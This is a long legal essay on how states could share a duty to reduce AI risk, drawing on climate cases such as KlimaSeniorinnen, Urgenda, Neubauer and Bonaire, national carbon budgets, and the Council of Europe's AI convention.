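# Dividing a duty to reduce AI risk fairly among states

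## What it means to share out a duty to reduce AI risk

A fair share is the part of a collective effort that one state must carry under some principle of fairness. Governments have argued for decades about their fair shares of the effort to limit climate change, and citizens have since taken the argument to court. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem. If states have a legal duty to protect people from serious AI risks, and several states could each have done something about the same AI system, someone has to decide how much of the duty each state bears.

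Suppose a company in California designs an AI model and trains it in a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Most of its customers are in Germany, and one of them uses the model to break into hospital computers in Switzerland, and patients die. The United States could have regulated the company, the United Arab Emirates could have set conditions on the data centre, Germany could have restricted the service, and Switzerland could have made its hospitals harder to attack. Which of these states owed what, and to whom?

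The European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty, gives part of an answer. Germany and Switzerland are parties to it, but the United States and the United Arab Emirates are not. The European Court of Human Rights treats jurisdiction as mainly territorial, so a state owes its duties under the Convention mainly to people on its own soil. The obvious state for the Swiss families to sue is therefore Switzerland, although it hosted neither the company nor the chips.

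### The duty to protect

The Court requires states to take steps to protect people's rights, as well as not violate those rights themselves. This duty to protect is called a positive obligation. The articles of the Convention that matter most for large-scale risks are Article 2, on the right to life, and Article 8, on respect for private and family life and the home.

The Court restated the relevant rules in its leading climate judgment, the *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). A state can be responsible for pollution that it did not cause if it failed to regulate private industry properly, and its duty to regulate covers the risks inherent in an activity as well as actual harm. These rules are relevant to AI because private companies do much of the building. The risk has to reach a certain threshold of severity, and there has to be a causal link between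 the risk and what the state failed to do. It is enough that reasonable measures had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", even if the harm might have happened anyway. The Swiss families would therefore only need to show that a stricter security rule had a real chance of stopping or softening the attack.

The legal standard of due diligence requires a state to take as much care as the risk and its means warrant, but not to guarantee the result. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that harm alone never proves a breach. Judges ask what the state knew or should have known, whether action could have helped, and whether it was reasonable to expect that action given the other interests at stake. Due diligence already divides the duty roughly, since a rich state full of AI companies must do more than a poor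 state with none, but it does not give each state a numerical share.

The Court has gone a little further than due diligence in climate law. Darian Pavli, a judge in the Swiss case, points out in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026) that other international courts have tended to define climate duties as duties of conduct, whereas the Court told states to reach net zero emissions, in principle within three decades. He considers that closer to a duty of outcome. A claimant in an AI case has no such end point to invoke and would probably have to rely on due diligence alone.

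The margin of appreciation is the discretion that the European Court of Human Rights leaves to national authorities. On climate change, the Court gives states little discretion over their aims and wide discretion over the means. If it took the same approach to AI, it could fault a government for having no safety objectives much more easily than for choosing audits over licences.

### The Swiss climate case

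The applicants were four women over 80 and Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, an association of more than 2,000 older women. They complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming and that heatwaves were damaging their health. They first petitioned the Swiss authorities in November 2016, but the authorities and two levels of courts turned them away without examining the substance of their complaints. The Court ruled on 9 April 2024. According to its press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), it found a breach of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one and, unanimously, a breach of the right of access to a court. Switzerland had not quantified its national emission limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had missed its own targets. The law required a 20% cut from 1990 levels by 2020, but the average cut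 over 2013–2020 was about 11%. The Court rejected the four women's individual complaints as inadmissible, so only the association won. After applying Article 8, the Court chose not to examine the case under Article 2, though it remarked that the principles under the two articles are very largely similar.

The Court said that Article 2 would apply only where there is a "real and imminent" risk to life. For climate change, it took this to mean a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat with some closeness in time to the harm. Wadud (2024) reads this as a loosening of the older test. Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented in part, thought the effects in the Swiss case were plainly too remote for Article 2. For AI, the difference between Articles 2 and 8 could be large. The families of patients who died in an attack have a familiar kind of Article 2 complaint. People worried about a model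 that a company may train in three years have a much weaker one. For them, Article 8, which also covers sufficiently severe risks to health and well-being, looks like the better basis for a complaint.

Even there, the judgment is an awkward precedent for two reasons. The first is that it is vague. In *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations* (2025), Stoyanova argues that the Court set out a careful account of causation but hardly used it, never returning to the "real prospect" test when it judged Switzerland's conduct, and that the duties stayed abstract. This matters for allocation because one way to work out how large a state's duty is is to ask which measures would have made a difference.

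The other is who may sue. The Court relaxed its rules on associations because it saw climate change as a common concern of humankind that calls for sharing burdens between generations. The Court declined to do the same in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy*, a case about the dumping of hazardous waste in Campania (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025, *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*). It could easily refuse an association formed to fight AI risk too.

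### Three decisions in any allocation

States have to make three separate decisions to split a shared duty. First, they decide what they are dividing. Second, they choose a counting basis, which defines a state's contribution to the risk, such as emissions on its territory in climate policy. Third, they choose an equity criterion, the rule that turns contributions and circumstances into shares, such as equal amounts per person or ability to pay.

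Climate policy usually divides the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping warming below a given limit. An invented example illustrates the other two decisions. State A has 30 million people and State B has 10 million. Each emits 60 units a year, but together they can emit only 80.

- With equal amounts per person, A gets 60 units and B gets 20. A carries on as before and B must cut 40.
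- If both states instead shrink in proportion to their present emissions, each gets 40 and each cuts 20. Only the equity criterion has changed.
- Now return to equal amounts per person, but charge B for 20 units that factories in A emit while making goods for B. B's count rises to 80 and it must cut 60, while A has 20 to spare. Only the counting basis has changed.

B's burden ranges from 20 to 60 across the three versions, even though the science is the same in all of them. In Strasbourg, cases involving Swiss imports and Norwegian exports have both raised the question of which emissions to count toward a country's total. The Court told Switzerland to quantify its emissions and do its part, but Pavli lists each country's fair share of the remaining carbon budget among the questions that have not yet come before the Court.

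### Four ways to count AI

For AI there are four candidate counting bases. The last column of the table applies each to the hospital example.

| Counting basis | What counts towards a state's share | State with the largest count |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The frontier developers it hosts: companies or institutes that train the most capable general-purpose AI models | United States |
| Compute | The chips and data centres on its territory that train and run AI models, and the processing they supply | United Arab Emirates |
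| Deployment | Making a model available for use, or using it, in the country | Germany |
| Capability | Its overall strength in AI: models, chips, skilled people, and the ability to test and regulate them | Probably the United States, with something for the other three |

These are working definitions, and each leaves something to decide. Compute could belong to the state where the chips are located, the state of the firm that owns them or the state of the firm that rents them, which in the example might be two or three different countries. Deployment could be counted by customers, queries or revenue. Capability is the hardest of the four to define because it measures two things. A state with strong AI companies and good engineers contributes more to the risk, and it also has more means to reduce it. Its contribution falls under the counting basis, and its means fall under the equity criterion.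 The UN climate convention separates the two, at least in its wording. It is based on "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", meaning that all states must act, though not all to the same degree, and that their means also matter.

None of the four bases assigns the main share of the duty to Switzerland, where the patients died. Switzerland has almost none of the developers, compute or deployment in the example, yet it has the clearest duty to those patients under the Convention. A state's small share of the world's AI therefore cannot by itself determine how much it owes its own residents.

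### What AI lacks

States can divide a carbon budget because a tonne emitted in Zurich has the same effect on the climate as a tonne emitted in Houston, so tonnes can be added up. AI risk cannot be added up by counting models. One badly secured model could do enormous damage while a thousand ordinary ones do very little, and halving the number of models in a country need not halve the danger. States could plausibly divide the effort of reducing the risk instead, such as providing inspectors, testing models, funding research and handling incidents.

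In this respect AI may be closer to the Court's older pollution cases than to climate change. The Court described those cases as involving a specific source of harm, people whom a court could identify as exposed to it, and measures that the authorities could apply at the source. A model or a data centre can also be a specific source, but it may be in a country that the victims cannot sue in Strasbourg.

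The duty itself is also only an assumption. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court tailored its reasoning to greenhouse gases. It took as fact that climate change exists and seriously threatens human rights, that states know this and can act, that the risks are lower if warming stays within 1.5°C, and that present efforts fall short. Neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened contested the science. Someone bringing a similar claim about AI would want a counterpart for each of these findings, and some are hard to supply. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business site, reports that researchers, industry figures and politicians still disagree about how realistic it is that AI systems will escape human control, and that some experts call the alarm exaggerated. Stoyanova, writing on AI in December 2025, found that human rights standards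 in this area were not yet very precise.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One treaty does impose AI duties on states themselves. The Council of Europe (2024), the human rights organisation to which the Court belongs, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Each party must keep activities throughout an AI system's life consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, including monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. It must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, set up independent oversight, report within two years of joining on what it has done, and exchange information with other parties.

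The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how. Stoyanova argues that this amounts to a positive obligation to regulate private actors. The obligation is loose, since the treaty is not intended to create new human rights obligations, according to its official explanatory report, and negotiators dropped earlier drafts that would have covered private companies directly.

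The treaty would not cover large parts of the hospital example even if all four states joined. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of the pre-release work in California and Abu Dhabi would therefore be exempt. The treaty would still cover the German customers, so in practice it applies more to deployment than to development.

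The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI sets no national shares and no numerical target. Measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm. The wording resembles the climate principle, but the measures required do not vary with a state's wealth or its AI industry. The only contributions that must be set under the convention are payments from parties outside the Council of Europe towards the meetings of the Conference of the Parties. The preparatory study had named cross-border harm as one of four gaps in existing law, but Stoyanova finds that most of the provisions states adopted deal with two of the other gaps.

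The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists twenty states and the European Union as signatories, but only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. The United States and Switzerland have signed, but the United Arab Emirates has not. As Portfolio points out, signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. But the Conference of the Parties, which could recommend additions such as national shares, cannot begin work until the treaty enters into force.

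## Switzerland's carbon budget and the duty of each state to do its part

As one of its defences, Switzerland told the European Court of Human Rights that it produced only about 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and that its omissions alone could not have caused the applicants' suffering. Lawyers call this the "drop in the ocean" argument. Most states could make it about climate change, and nearly every state outside the United States and China could make it about AI. A court that accepts the argument does not reach the question of how large each state's share of the duty is.

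### Why a state cannot point to the others

In paragraphs 442 to 444 of the judgment, the Court dealt with the argument by starting from the UN climate convention and its principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. It concluded that each state has its own share of responsibility, and that what a state must do depends on its own capabilities, whatever any other state does or fails to do. A state should therefore not "evade its responsibility by pointing to the responsibility of other States", even if those states have never joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

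The Court also found support in cases unrelated to climate. In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), Belgium had sent an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece, where the authorities held him in degrading conditions. The Court held each country responsible for its own part. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law, likewise holds that when several states are responsible for one wrong, each answers for its own conduct, judged by its own obligations. The Court added that each state has its own climate responsibilities within its territory.

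This second argument would probably matter more in an AI case. No AI treaty in force contains the climate convention's principle, so a claimant could not simply reuse the Court's first argument. But the rule that each state answers for its own conduct does not depend on climate law. In the hospital example, Switzerland would struggle to defend itself by saying that the developer was in California and the data centre in Abu Dhabi. The families would still have to show what Switzerland itself should have done.

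They would also have to meet the "real prospect" test, which comes from cases such as *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), about the sexual abuse of a pupil in an Irish school. Nobody can prove that Swiss emission cuts would have prevented a particular heatwave, but it is much easier to show that the cuts would have reduced the harm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change, found a near-linear relationship between cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and warming, so every tonne a state avoids reduces the warming a little. Cordelia Bähr, the association's lead lawyer, includes the IPCC's finding among the extracts in her *Summary of the judgment of the Grand Chamber* (2024).

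The Court did not spell out this connection in paragraph 444, but it conceded that the causal link between one state's failings and the harm to its residents is "more tenuous and indirect" than in a case about local pollution. No such connection exists for AI, where a stricter licence might prevent a disaster or achieve nothing. A claimant would therefore need evidence about that particular measure.

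In paragraph 442, the Court tied the size of Switzerland's part to its capability but did not quantify capability, so we still don't know how large that part is. Because Switzerland is rich, its part would presumably be larger than its 0.1% share of emissions suggests.

### Why the Court wanted a number

Article 8 requires a state to "do its part" to protect people from the serious effects of climate change. The Court accepted that each state has to define its own path to carbon neutrality according to its emissions and circumstances, so the global temperature goal is not enough to determine whether a state has done its part. In paragraph 550, the Court listed what it would look for when judging a state's path.

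The Court will look first for a target date for carbon neutrality and the carbon budget that remains until then, "or another equivalent method of quantification of future GHG [greenhouse gas] emissions". It will also look for interim targets, evidence that the state is meeting them, updates based on the best available evidence, and timely and consistent legislation. It weighs all of these together, so failing on one does not necessarily amount to a breach.

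Warming depends on total emissions over time, so a target date for reaching zero is not enough. Suppose a country emits 30 million tonnes a year in 2020 and promises to reach zero by 2050. If it cuts emissions in a straight line from 2020, it will emit 450 million tonnes in total. If it holds emissions steady until 2040 and then cuts them in a straight line, it will emit 750 million. Both paths keep the promise, but the second contributes two-thirds more to warming. A carbon budget rules out the late start by capping total emissions.

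Switzerland had a climate target for 2050 but had not set a carbon budget. It argued, citing a 2012 policy brief from the university ETH Zurich, that there was no established method for calculating a country's carbon budget or fair share. It said that its policy nevertheless came close to a budget, and that its pledge under the Paris Agreement reflected its fair share, given its low emissions, capacity to contribute and ability to bear the costs.

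The applicants' experts showed that a Swiss carbon budget could be calculated using the policy brief, the government's own source. They applied its method to the IPCC's newer estimate of the global budget and got 381 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent from the start of 2022. To stay within that, Switzerland would need to reach net zero by 2040, ten years ahead of its own target. However, the experts thought the method had shortcomings that made it unsuitable for setting fair shares.

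The Court rejected the government's argument in paragraphs 570 to 572. It was not convinced that a state could have effective climate rules without quantifying its national emission limits "through a carbon budget or otherwise". It added that a Paris pledge could not easily make up for a missing budget, given the importance that the IPCC attached to budgets. It noted that EU climate law provides for indicative budgets, and it agreed with Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which had already rejected the claim that a national budget is impossible to determine. The Court seems right, because a government can choose a method and defend its choice even when states disagree about which method is fairest. A government facing an AI claim would probably make the same argument, and with more justification, since no scientific body has published a global quantity of AI risk for states to divide.

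The Court gave no formula or figure for a state's fair share. It saw no need to resolve the parties' dispute over the fair-share studies the applicants had submitted, because the gaps in Swiss climate policy were enough to establish a breach. It left Switzerland to work out the remedy with the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that supervises how states carry out the Court's judgments.

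### How the applicants got to 0.44 billion tonnes

The applicants did offer a figure, which the Court reported in paragraph 569. It takes four steps to reproduce.

1. Start with the global budget. The IPCC estimated that from the beginning of 2020 the world could emit 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and have a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. For an 83% chance, the budget was 300 billion. Both figures appear in paragraph 110 of the judgment, which Bähr's summary reprints.
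2. Find Switzerland's share of the world's population. The applicants' experts put it at 0.1099%, or about one person in 910.
3. Multiply. 400 × 0.001099 = 0.4396, so Switzerland gets about 0.44 billion tonnes for a 67% chance. 300 × 0.001099 = 0.3297, so it gets about 0.33 billion for an 83% chance.
4. Subtract what Switzerland plans to emit. If it cuts its carbon dioxide emissions by 34% by 2030 and by 75% by 2040, it uses up the 0.44 billion tonnes around 2034 and the 0.33 billion by 2030.

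The dates are consistent with each other. Both imply average emissions of about 30 million tonnes a year.

The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on several choices that cannot be settled scientifically. One is how much risk to accept. Raising the chance of meeting the temperature limit from 67% to 83% cuts the Swiss budget by a quarter. A 2018 IPCC report gave a global budget of 580 billion tonnes for a 50% chance, and the same population share of that would be about 640 million tonnes, nearly twice the strictest figure. The Court quoted both of the applicants' results and did not choose between them. Another choice is the starting date. Counting from 2020 ignores everything Switzerland emitted before then, which favours a country that industrialised early.

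The association used equal amounts per person to show that Switzerland failed even a lenient test, though it did not think equal amounts were fair. Under the studies it preferred, Switzerland would have to cut emissions by 160% to 200% or more from 1990 levels by 2030, which is only possible if a country removes carbon from the air or pays for reductions abroad. The government called these studies subjective and said following them would put a disproportionate strain on the country.

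The lenient test was enough for the Court, which observed that Switzerland's strategy allowed more emissions than "even" an equal-per-person approach would entitle it to. The experts later calculated that Swiss targets would use 0.2073% of the global budget remaining from 2022, almost double the country's share of the world's population.

The Court therefore based a state's part on its population in paragraph 569, whereas in paragraph 442 it based that part on the state's capabilities. The two approaches are compatible if equal amounts per person are the most a rich state can claim, but the Court did not say so. Anyone who wants to derive a rule for AI from the judgment has to decide which passage to follow.

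### Must the number be a fair share?

Everyone agrees that the Court wanted Switzerland to quantify its emissions. They disagree about whether any figure reached in good faith is enough, or whether the figure must be a fair share of what the whole world can still emit.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen Judgment* (2025), Bähr argues that a state must start from the global budget for 1.5°C, work out its fair share, and then base its climate strategy on that share. She objects that adding up the emissions a state already plans and calling the total a budget reverses this order. She compares it to a child who wants a toy that costs 100 francs and cannot learn from the price how much is in the piggy bank.

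Some of Bähr's best evidence is that, before the hearing, the Court asked both sides how to assess each state's "fair share" in terms of a national carbon budget. The judgment doesn't answer that question. Bähr presumes that the judges thought the link to the global budget too obvious to spell out. But they may also have chosen to leave the question open, and the seventeen judges may have found it easier to agree that Switzerland needed a number than to agree on how to calculate it.

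Eckes, in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, and the legal scholar Kelleher, in a co-written Verfassungsblog post, *Quantifying Fair Share Carbon Budgets* (2025), also find that a state has a duty to quantify its fair share. Kelleher treats the carbon budget as one of a state's climate aims, for which the margin of appreciation is narrow, rather than as a means of achieving them. On that view, the Court could closely scrutinize a formula that favored the government that chose it. If the budget were a means, the Court would probably object only if the state had set no budget or an indefensible one.

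Chris Hilson, another legal scholar, was less sure how far the ruling went. He wrote on a Columbia Law School blog that most of it was procedural. In his reading, states need a rigorous framework, but the Court does not dictate how ambitious their policies must be, apart from net neutrality around mid-century. He found the passages on carbon budgets the most ambiguous part of the ruling.

The Swiss government took the least demanding view. According to Bähr, who was opposing counsel, it told the Committee of Ministers that it was not prepared to review its climate targets. In September 2024 it presented its planned emissions from 2020 onwards, 660 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, as its carbon budget. In March 2025 the Committee refused to close the case and invited Switzerland to show that its policy rested on a national carbon budget calculated by a method that met the Court's requirements.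 It also pointed out that even with the method most generous to Switzerland, experts had calculated a much smaller budget, which the country would use up by 2032 on its current path. The Committee planned to return to the matter in September 2025.

The lower figure comes from a report that the association and Greenpeace Switzerland commissioned in response to the judgment. Its comparison with the other numbers in the table is only approximate, because some cover carbon dioxide alone and others include other greenhouse gases (CO2e).

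| Basis of the figure | Million tonnes | Period | Share of a global budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person from 2020, 67% chance of 1.5°C | 440 CO2 | From 2020 | Yes |
| Equal per person from 2020, 83% chance | 330 CO2 | From 2020 | Yes |
| Method of the 2012 policy brief | 381 CO2e | From 2022 | Yes |
| Equal per person counted from 2015, 50% chance | 260 CO2 | From 2023 | Yes |
| Swiss government's planned emissions | 660 CO2e | 2020–2050 | No |

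Unlike the other figures, the government's is based on what Switzerland plans to emit, so those plans can never exceed it. A court could not use such a figure to judge whether a state was doing its part, which is the strongest reason to think that the judges meant something else.

The wording of the judgment is less helpful to Bähr. In paragraph 550 the Court asked for quantification in line with "national and/or global" commitments, so a government could argue that a budget based on its national targets is enough. In paragraph 572 it criticised Switzerland for having no measure "attempting to quantify" its budget, and it confirmed that states have wide discretion over the methods that determine the details of their policies. In a case that Greenpeace brought over the Caribbean island of Bonaire, a Dutch district court read the judgment's phrase "or otherwise" as leaving the method open.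 Natté replies in *Fair Share in Greenpeace Bonaire*, a post for Völkerrechtsblog, that an alternative method must still meaningfully capture the state's fair share of the global budget.

Commentators also disagree about the Court's deadline for net neutrality, "within, in principle, the next three decades". Bähr argues that this can only describe the global average, since Switzerland already had a 2050 target and lost anyway. If she is right, rich states must reach net neutrality sooner. Judge Pavli, writing for Verfassungsblog in June 2026, treats the deadline as a goal for each state, and suggests that "in principle" might allow poorer ones more time. The passage is about what "each Contracting State" must do, which supports Pavli's reading. Switzerland's loss is weak evidence for either reading, because the Court also objected that the new climate law was not yet in force and that Switzerland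 had no rules for 2025 to 2030.

Pavli partly supports Bähr on the main point. He thinks the duty to quantify merely reflects humanity's limited carbon budget, and he writes that the sums will not add up unless states convert it into national or perhaps regional budgets. But he lists both fair shares and the methods for calculating them among the questions that have yet to reach the Court, and he notes that it has ruled only once on the merits of a country's climate duties. It would be odd for a judge in the case to write this if the Court had already settled the matter. The safest conclusion is that the Court has held that states must quantify their emissions, and that its reasoning strongly suggests a duty to quantify a fair share, which it has not yet confirmed.

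### A budget that has already run out

If Bähr is right, Switzerland may owe something it can't deliver. Bluwstein (2026), in *The Trouble with Carbon Budgets, Offsets and Removals in Climate Litigation* (European Journal of International Law), calls this an implementation paradox. He argues that the Court endorsed a national carbon budget and responsibility for the emissions embedded in imports, but avoided the question of offsets and carbon removal. Switzerland's fair-share budget is already negative, so respecting it would require an abrupt halt to emissions, which he thinks no state could bear. An equal-per-person budget is still positive, but so little of it is left that staying within it would require cuts of unprecedented speed, well beyond those of the COVID-19 lockdowns.

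The report that the association commissioned supports him on the figures. It found that, after accounting for Switzerland's wealth and its emissions since 1990, the budget had run out in 1999. On the equal-per-person basis most generous to Switzerland, 260 million tonnes remained at the start of 2023, and the country would have to reach net zero carbon dioxide by 2038. By a rough calculation, if emissions started at about 35 million tonnes a year and fell in a straight line to zero over fifteen years, they would total 260 million tonnes. That would require cutting about 2.3 million tonnes, or a fifteenth of the starting level, every year. Swiss law for 2021 to 2024 required annual cuts of 1.5% of the 1990 level, and from 2022 Switzerland could make up to a quarter of the reduction abroad.

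Bähr answers that states only have to do what is feasible. If the most ambitious domestic measures are not enough, she says, states can make up the difference by removing carbon permanently and by reducing emissions in other countries. The Court's older environmental case law supports her first point, since it forbids placing an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. Her second point relies on offsets, which Bluwstein considers questionable, and on promises of carbon removal, which he considers highly speculative. The Court noted that Switzerland was counting on reductions abroad but did not rule on whether they were an acceptable way for Switzerland to do its part.

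Bluwstein's objection is powerful against a budget that caps what a country may emit at home, but weaker against one that measures what a country owes. The applicants told the Court that their studies determined only the size of Switzerland's share, and that the country could meet part of it by supporting states with less responsibility and fewer means. A negative budget is then a debt, which a country can owe even if meeting it takes decades. The distinction between how much a state owes and where it does the work would also matter for AI. A state with no frontier developer cannot inspect one at home, but it can help pay for inspectors elsewhere.

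## Dutch and German courts asked to fix a national share

The Court let Switzerland work out its own number. National judges have found the question harder to avoid, because claimants have asked them to order cuts of a particular size. Dutch judges ordered such a cut in *Urgenda*. German judges in 2021 and Dutch judges in 2026 declined to do so, but still ruled against their governments.

### Urgenda and the 25% minimum

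The Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, wanted the Netherlands to emit 40% less greenhouse gas in 2020 than in 1990 or, failing that, at least 25% less. The Hague District Court (2015) ordered a cut of at least 25%, when Dutch policy was on course for 17% at most. The Hague Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2018. The Dutch Supreme Court did the same in December 2019, holding that Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliged the Netherlands to make the cut.

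The figure came from a 2007 IPCC report, which gave a range of emissions cuts of 25 to 40% for developed countries as a group if the world was to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The Dutch Supreme Court took the range as a widely shared view of what was necessary because governments had referred to it repeatedly at UN climate conferences, although it was not law and did not apply to any single country. The Netherlands was a rich member of the group and gave no good reason why it should do less than the others. It had aimed for 30% until 2011, when it switched to a weaker EU target that it never showed was enough. The judges chose 25%, the lowest number in the range, so that they could set a minimum and leave any further cuts to politicians.

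Benoit Mayer, a scholar of climate law, objects that benchmarks of this kind are elusive. States have never agreed on a formula for dividing the effort, so a global temperature goal does not determine what any one country must do. The *Urgenda* figure partly supports his objection. Researchers had to assume how much poorer countries would do to produce a range for rich ones, and there is no scientific reason to prefer 25% to 33%. The judges chose 25% to intrude as little as possible. That choice is defensible because, if every figure in the accepted range is at least 25%, a government that plans for less falls short whichever figure is right.

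The order also proved hard to enforce. The legal scholars Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt write in *The Bonaire Climate Case* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the government did little to carry it out, even though it was enforceable from 2015. The Netherlands eventually complied, helped considerably by the COVID-19 pandemic and low gas prices.

### Neubauer and the expert budget

Luisa Neubauer, a German climate activist, and other mostly young complainants challenged Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 because they thought it did far too little. The Act required a 55% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 and set annual limits up to that year, but left later limits to a government decree in 2025.

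In its March 2021 decision, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used a national carbon budget from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a group of experts that advises the government. The Council took the IPCC's estimate of what the world could still emit for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C and divided it equally per person. Germany's share was 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The emissions that the Federal Climate Change Act allowed up to 2030 would leave less than 1 billion tonnes of that.

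The judges rejected the argument that nobody can determine Germany's share. They held that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities still gives some guidance, and that Germany may not choose its contribution arbitrarily just because the exact amount is open to dispute. This seems right, because a principle can rule out some answers without settling on one. For instance, a rich country with high past emissions could hardly read "differentiated responsibilities" as entitling it to more than its population share.

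Even so, the judges did not turn 6.7 billion tonnes into a legal limit. The global estimate was uncertain and the division between countries involved value judgments, so they could not say that the 2030 target breached the constitution. They found the breach in the Act's lack of rules for the years after 2030. By allowing such high emissions early on, the Act risked forcing drastic cuts later, which would restrict almost every kind of freedom because almost everything people do still causes emissions. The judges considered a rough budget sufficient evidence that the Act spread the burden unevenly over time.

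The judges gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out the later path for cutting emissions. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045, although the judges had required neither figure.

### What Greenpeace asked for in the Bonaire case

Bonaire, a Caribbean island of about 26,000 people, became part of the country of the Netherlands in 2010. According to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits, Greenpeace Netherlands and eight residents sued the Dutch state in January 2024, but only Greenpeace's claim was admissible. The Hague District Court (2026) gave judgment on 28 January 2026.

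Part of the case was about protecting the island from heat and rising seas. The judges found that the state had discriminated against the islanders by acting later and less systematically there than in the European Netherlands. The other part was about the Dutch share of global emission cuts, on which Greenpeace made a series of alternative requests.

| Greenpeace's request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Net zero by 2030 for all greenhouse gases, or 95% below 1990 levels, with credit for cuts that Dutch climate finance achieves abroad. Failing that, net zero carbon dioxide by the end of 2031, or within a budget of 448 million tonnes from 2024 | Refused |
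| Net zero emissions on Dutch territory by 2040, or 95% or 90% below 1990 levels | Refused |
| A national carbon budget within six months, no larger than an equal share per person | Refused, but the state must disclose the emission allowance behind its policy |
| Interim targets, including a binding one for 2040 | Ordered for the whole period to 2050, with the state choosing the levels within UN agreements |

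The budget of 448 million tonnes appears to be an equal share per person. The Netherlands has about 0.22% of the world's population, which would make the global budget roughly 200 billion tonnes. The Dutch budget also fits the 2031 deadline, because emissions that fall in a straight line from 112 million tonnes a year to zero over eight years total 448 million tonnes. If carbon dioxide emissions fell in the same way from that level to zero by 2040, they would total 896 million tonnes, twice the budget. Greenpeace could accept 2040 for domestic emissions because it expected the Netherlands to make up the difference abroad.

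### Why the judges found the Dutch share unfair

Dutch law set a target of cutting emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and required net zero by 2050. Following *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the judges assessed Dutch climate policy as a whole.

The Hague District Court began with the Sharm el-Sheikh Implementation Plan, the outcome of a UN climate conference, in which governments recognised that global emissions had to fall by 43% by 2030 from 2019 levels. The court treated this world average as the least that a developed country must do. It saw strong signs that the Dutch target was lower, because the target used a different base year and did not fully count aviation and shipping, which are large sources of emissions in a country with Schiphol Airport and the port of Rotterdam.

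The base year may matter less than it seems. Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1990 and 80 in 2019. A 55% cut from 1990 leaves it with 45 units, and a 43% cut from 2019 leaves it with 45.6. The two targets are nearly the same for this country, so any shortfall has to come from emissions that the national target leaves out.

The judges also criticised grandfathering, which bases a country's future share on its past emissions and so gives the largest shares to the countries that polluted most. In the earlier example, this rule gave States A and B equal amounts despite A's larger population. The judges did not call grandfathering illegal, but they held that relying on an internationally controversial method can count against a state, and the Dutch state accepted that grandfathering was controversial. Its Ministry of Finance had also warned in September 2023 that the country would exceed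 its remaining carbon budget within two years.

Dutch policy allowed emissions per person well above the world's average carbon budget per person. The state never explained how this fitted with the treaties, which expect developed countries to lead and to consider later generations. The judges said that exceeding the average "requires explanation", not that it is never allowed, and they counted the lack of an explanation against the state.

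Some of the other defects had little to do with fairness. Both sides agreed that the Netherlands had less than a 5% chance of meeting its own 2030 target, and the state had no coherent set of measures for 2030 to 2050.

The state had also not made clear how much of the global budget it was claiming. It pointed to EU instruments, but these would cover only 80% of Dutch emissions from 2027, and the EU had not told the UN how its joint target was divided among its members. Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026) reports that the state's lawyer saw the EU's 55% target as only a duty of effort for the Netherlands alone. If states could adopt a joint target without dividing it, and each could then refer claimants to the group, nobody would be accountable for the total. The judges did not allow this. EU members could try the same defence on AI, which they also regulate together.

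Greenpeace argued unsuccessfully that the Netherlands had to cut its own emissions faster than the agreed minimum because rich countries owe more. The judges agreed that they do, but held that rich countries may provide the extra effort in other ways, such as by helping other countries cut emissions or adapt to climate change.

### An order without a figure

The Hague District Court declared that Dutch climate policy did not make an equitable contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C, but it did not say what an equitable contribution would be. Dutch judges may order the state to achieve an objective, but not to pass a law with specific content. The court held that this rule barred it from ordering the dates and percentages Greenpeace sought.

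Instead, they gave the state eighteen months to write absolute emission targets for the whole economy into national law, with interim targets up to 2050. The state must also disclose within that period how much it thinks the Netherlands may still emit. In March, the Hague District Court (2026) rejected a request to correct the wording of this order because it found no obvious mistakes.

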